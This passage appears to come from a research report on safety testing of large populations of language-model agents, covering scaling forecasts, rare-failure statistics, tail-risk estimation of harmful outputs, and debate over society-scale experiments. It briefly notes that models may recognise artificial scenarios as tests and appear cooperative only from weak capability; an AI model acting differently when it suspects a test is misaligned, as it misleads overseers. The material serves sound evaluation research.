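Each size is four times the previous one because many effects of population size depend on the ratios between sizes. If a forecast is a straight line against the logarithm of N and every result has standard error s, fitting it to 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 agents gives a standard error of 1.2s at 4,096. Fitting it to 256, 512, 768 and 1,024 agents gives 2.0s and uses nearly twice as many agents in total. Lourie and colleagues also recommend a few well-separated sizes over many close together. Itkin spaces sizes the same way for surrogates and continues far past the target, which would be too expensive for almost anyone using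 live agents.

The researchers need to state what stays fixed as the population grows. In this study, every agent had the same prompt at every population size, could see the latest choices of 20 random others, and could make 20 choices of its own, so total computation grows with the number of agents. If agents in the planned system would see everyone's choices, the researchers should test that arrangement instead.

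Five models would be a reasonable minimum, with three of increasing capability from one company and two from other companies. Comparing the three models from one company gives the clearest view of the effect of capability, although they also differ in other ways. The other two help show whether a pattern is specific to that company's training. Experiments should test every model at every population size, since the effect of size may depend on the model.

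The researchers would then use only part of the data to make their forecasts:

| | 16 to 1,024 agents | 4,096 agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Four older models** | used to fit the forecasts | withheld, tests population size |
| **Newest model** | withheld, tests capability | withheld, tests both together |

For the newest model, forecasters could use benchmark scores and single-agent tests, but not results from group runs. Before anyone runs the withheld conditions, the researchers should deposit their forecasts in a dated public archive, along with the size of error that would count as failure. The forecasts should include simple baselines, such as "no change from 1,024 agents" and the sum of the separate effects of population size and model. If an elaborate theory predicts no better than these baselines, the test gives no reason to trust it for larger populations.

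Each run counts as one observation, however many agents it contains. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) show why in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, using populations of eight copies of a Qwen model. For 30 rounds, the copies discussed a budget in pairs. They answered a short personality questionnaire before and after. Their answers shifted by 0.18 points more per trait than those of copies that had the same instructions but no conversations.

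Conversation may not be the main cause of the extra shift. Copies that wrote alone for the same number of turns showed about three quarters of it, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. A study of population size should therefore include agents that work alone for equally long, so that an effect of long histories isn't mistaken for an effect of interacting with other agents.

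With 400-token prompts and 20 runs at each size, the study would use about 870 million tokens per model. At the prices given earlier, this would cost $7,000 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $87 for GPT-6 Luna, with the largest size accounting for three quarters of the cost. Twenty runs are enough to estimate an average that varies little between runs, but not how often a yes-or-no outcome occurs.

A correct forecast for 4,096 agents would make a forecast for 16,000 fairly credible. It would support a forecast for a million much less, because the agents' behavior could change at a threshold anywhere in between.

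### Failures too rare for a small test

Rare failures are a problem even if nothing about the agents changes with population size. Suppose that each agent independently misbehaves on a given day with probability p = 1/10,000. The probability of at least one case among N agents is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Agents (N) | Chance of at least one case | Average number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
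| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

Suppose each agent independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misbehaving on a given day. A one-day test with 50 agents would almost certainly find nothing, while a system of 100,000 would almost certainly produce a case on its first day. Watching the 50 agents for 2,000 days would provide as many chances to see an agent misbehave as watching 100,000 for one day, but far fewer chances to see two misbehave together, because 50 agents form only 1,225 possible pairs and 100,000 form about 5 billion. If harm requires two misbehaving agents that can find each other, a one-day test with 50 agents has about a 0.001% chance of containing such a pair, while the larger system would contain about 50 pairs on an average day.

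As with repeated runs, a test with no failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate, about 3/n at 95% confidence for n independent observations. For 50 agents the bound is 5.8%, which would allow 5,800 misbehaving agents among 100,000. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent observations without a failure. Getting the chance of any failure among 100,000 agents below 1% would take about 30 million.

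Correlation between copies weakens the bound because it leaves fewer independent observations. In the extreme case, a shared trigger such as a faulty software update makes every copy misbehave at once. Fifty agents watched for 30 days then provide 30 observations instead of 1,500, and the bound rises from 0.2% to 9.5%. Zheng and colleagues estimate that treating their eight copies as independent would overstate the sample size by a factor of up to 1.91, so the eight could count as only about four. With the same correlation, 50 agents would count as about seven, and the bound after a test with no failures would be roughly 35% instead of 5.8%. Their estimate is for questionnaire answers, and failures could be more or less correlated.

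Correlation also changes how failures are spread over time in deployment. If all 100,000 agents share one trigger with a daily probability of 1 in 10,000, no agent fails on almost all days, but when the trigger occurs, all 100,000 fail together. The average is still ten failures per day, so the average alone can't show whether to expect a few failures regularly or a rare day when every agent fails.

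### Estimating rare failures without waiting for them

Researchers can measure the probability of some failures long before anyone sees one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 313 harmful requests. The model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them when it answered each once, using its most likely wording. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

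Measuring how often a model gives a rare harmful answer can take many attempts. One study reduced the number with *importance sampling*, which meant altering the model to make harmful answers more common, then correcting for the alteration. If the altered model gives a particular harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each appearance counts as one thousandth of a case. This method cut the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20.

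In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each request in a test produces a harmful output, then fit a line to a transformed version of the ten highest probabilities. They use the line to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of requests. For dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true maximum 86% of the time. The method assumes that requests in deployment resemble those in the test, but attackers have a strong incentive to send requests that don't.

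Both methods deal with a single model answering separate requests. In a group, one agent's output changes what the next agent reads, so the probabilities measured before the agents interact may no longer apply. Importance sampling also becomes unstable, because the correction for a run is the product of the corrections for every agent's output. If each of 50 outputs had a correction of 1.5, the run's correction would be about 600 million, and one unusual run could determine the whole estimate.

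The safety factor that Reid and colleagues propose is a rougher allowance. Multiplying an observed failure rate of zero still gives zero, so after a test with no failures it makes more sense to multiply the upper bound. If 300 runs without a failure give an upper bound of 1%, a factor of 5 would mean planning for a 5% failure rate.

The strongest objection is that no factor is large enough if failure is impossible below some population size and certain above it. Reid and colleagues would answer that the factor is only one part of their approach, which also includes staged pilots and monitoring. An explicit factor is also easy to correct. For example, if the simulated rate was 2% and a pilot finds 12%, the factor should have been at least 6. They recommend provoking rare failures, for instance by adding a malfunctioning agent, instead of repeating ordinary runs and hoping that one appears.

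### Larger experiments or better measurements of agents?

Supporters of society-scale experiments argue that some dynamics appear only with many agents and realistic detail, so small games and simple theories will miss them. Researchers can also run these experiments on the models that companies plan to deploy, which was never possible with human societies. Even if the results are inconclusive, they can help theorists choose which dynamics to analyse.

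The main objection is that a laboratory society is short-lived and artificial, and that its cost limits researchers to a tiny sample of possible starting conditions. Making it more realistic may mean giving agents internet access, which creates the risks the experiment is meant to study. Supporters reply that fast agents will interact mostly with one another, so the simulation can leave out more of the outside world, and that building the tools now will make later experiments more informative. The first argument is stronger for agents that trade with each other than for agents whose decisions depend on people.

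In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli proposes instead to measure properties such as trustworthiness, willingness to punish and the ability to model others, using many different tasks for each. Separate research would establish how each property affects groups. Tilli argues for this approach because current models react strongly to framing, have probably seen the standard games in training, and may recognise an artificial scenario as a test. They may also appear cooperative only because they are not yet good at pursuing goals.

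But a list of properties may leave out an important one, and some may matter only in combination. A later abstract, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, extends the proposal to properties that appear only when an agent interacts with others. Tilli also accepts that simulations are useful for checking whether agents with known properties produce the predicted outcomes.

The majority force is already a property of this kind, but the effect of the one-sentence tally on GPT-4o shows that a value measured with one prompt may not describe the same model in another system. Even so, cheap measurements of single agents can help researchers decide which large experiments are worth paying for. If the theory predicts agreement among 5,000 agents for every plausible value of the majority force, a live run of that size will probably add little beyond a check on the theory. If the plausible values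 range from 3 to 5, the theory predicts permanent disagreement at one end and full agreement at the other, and a few runs with 5,000 agents could show which occurs.
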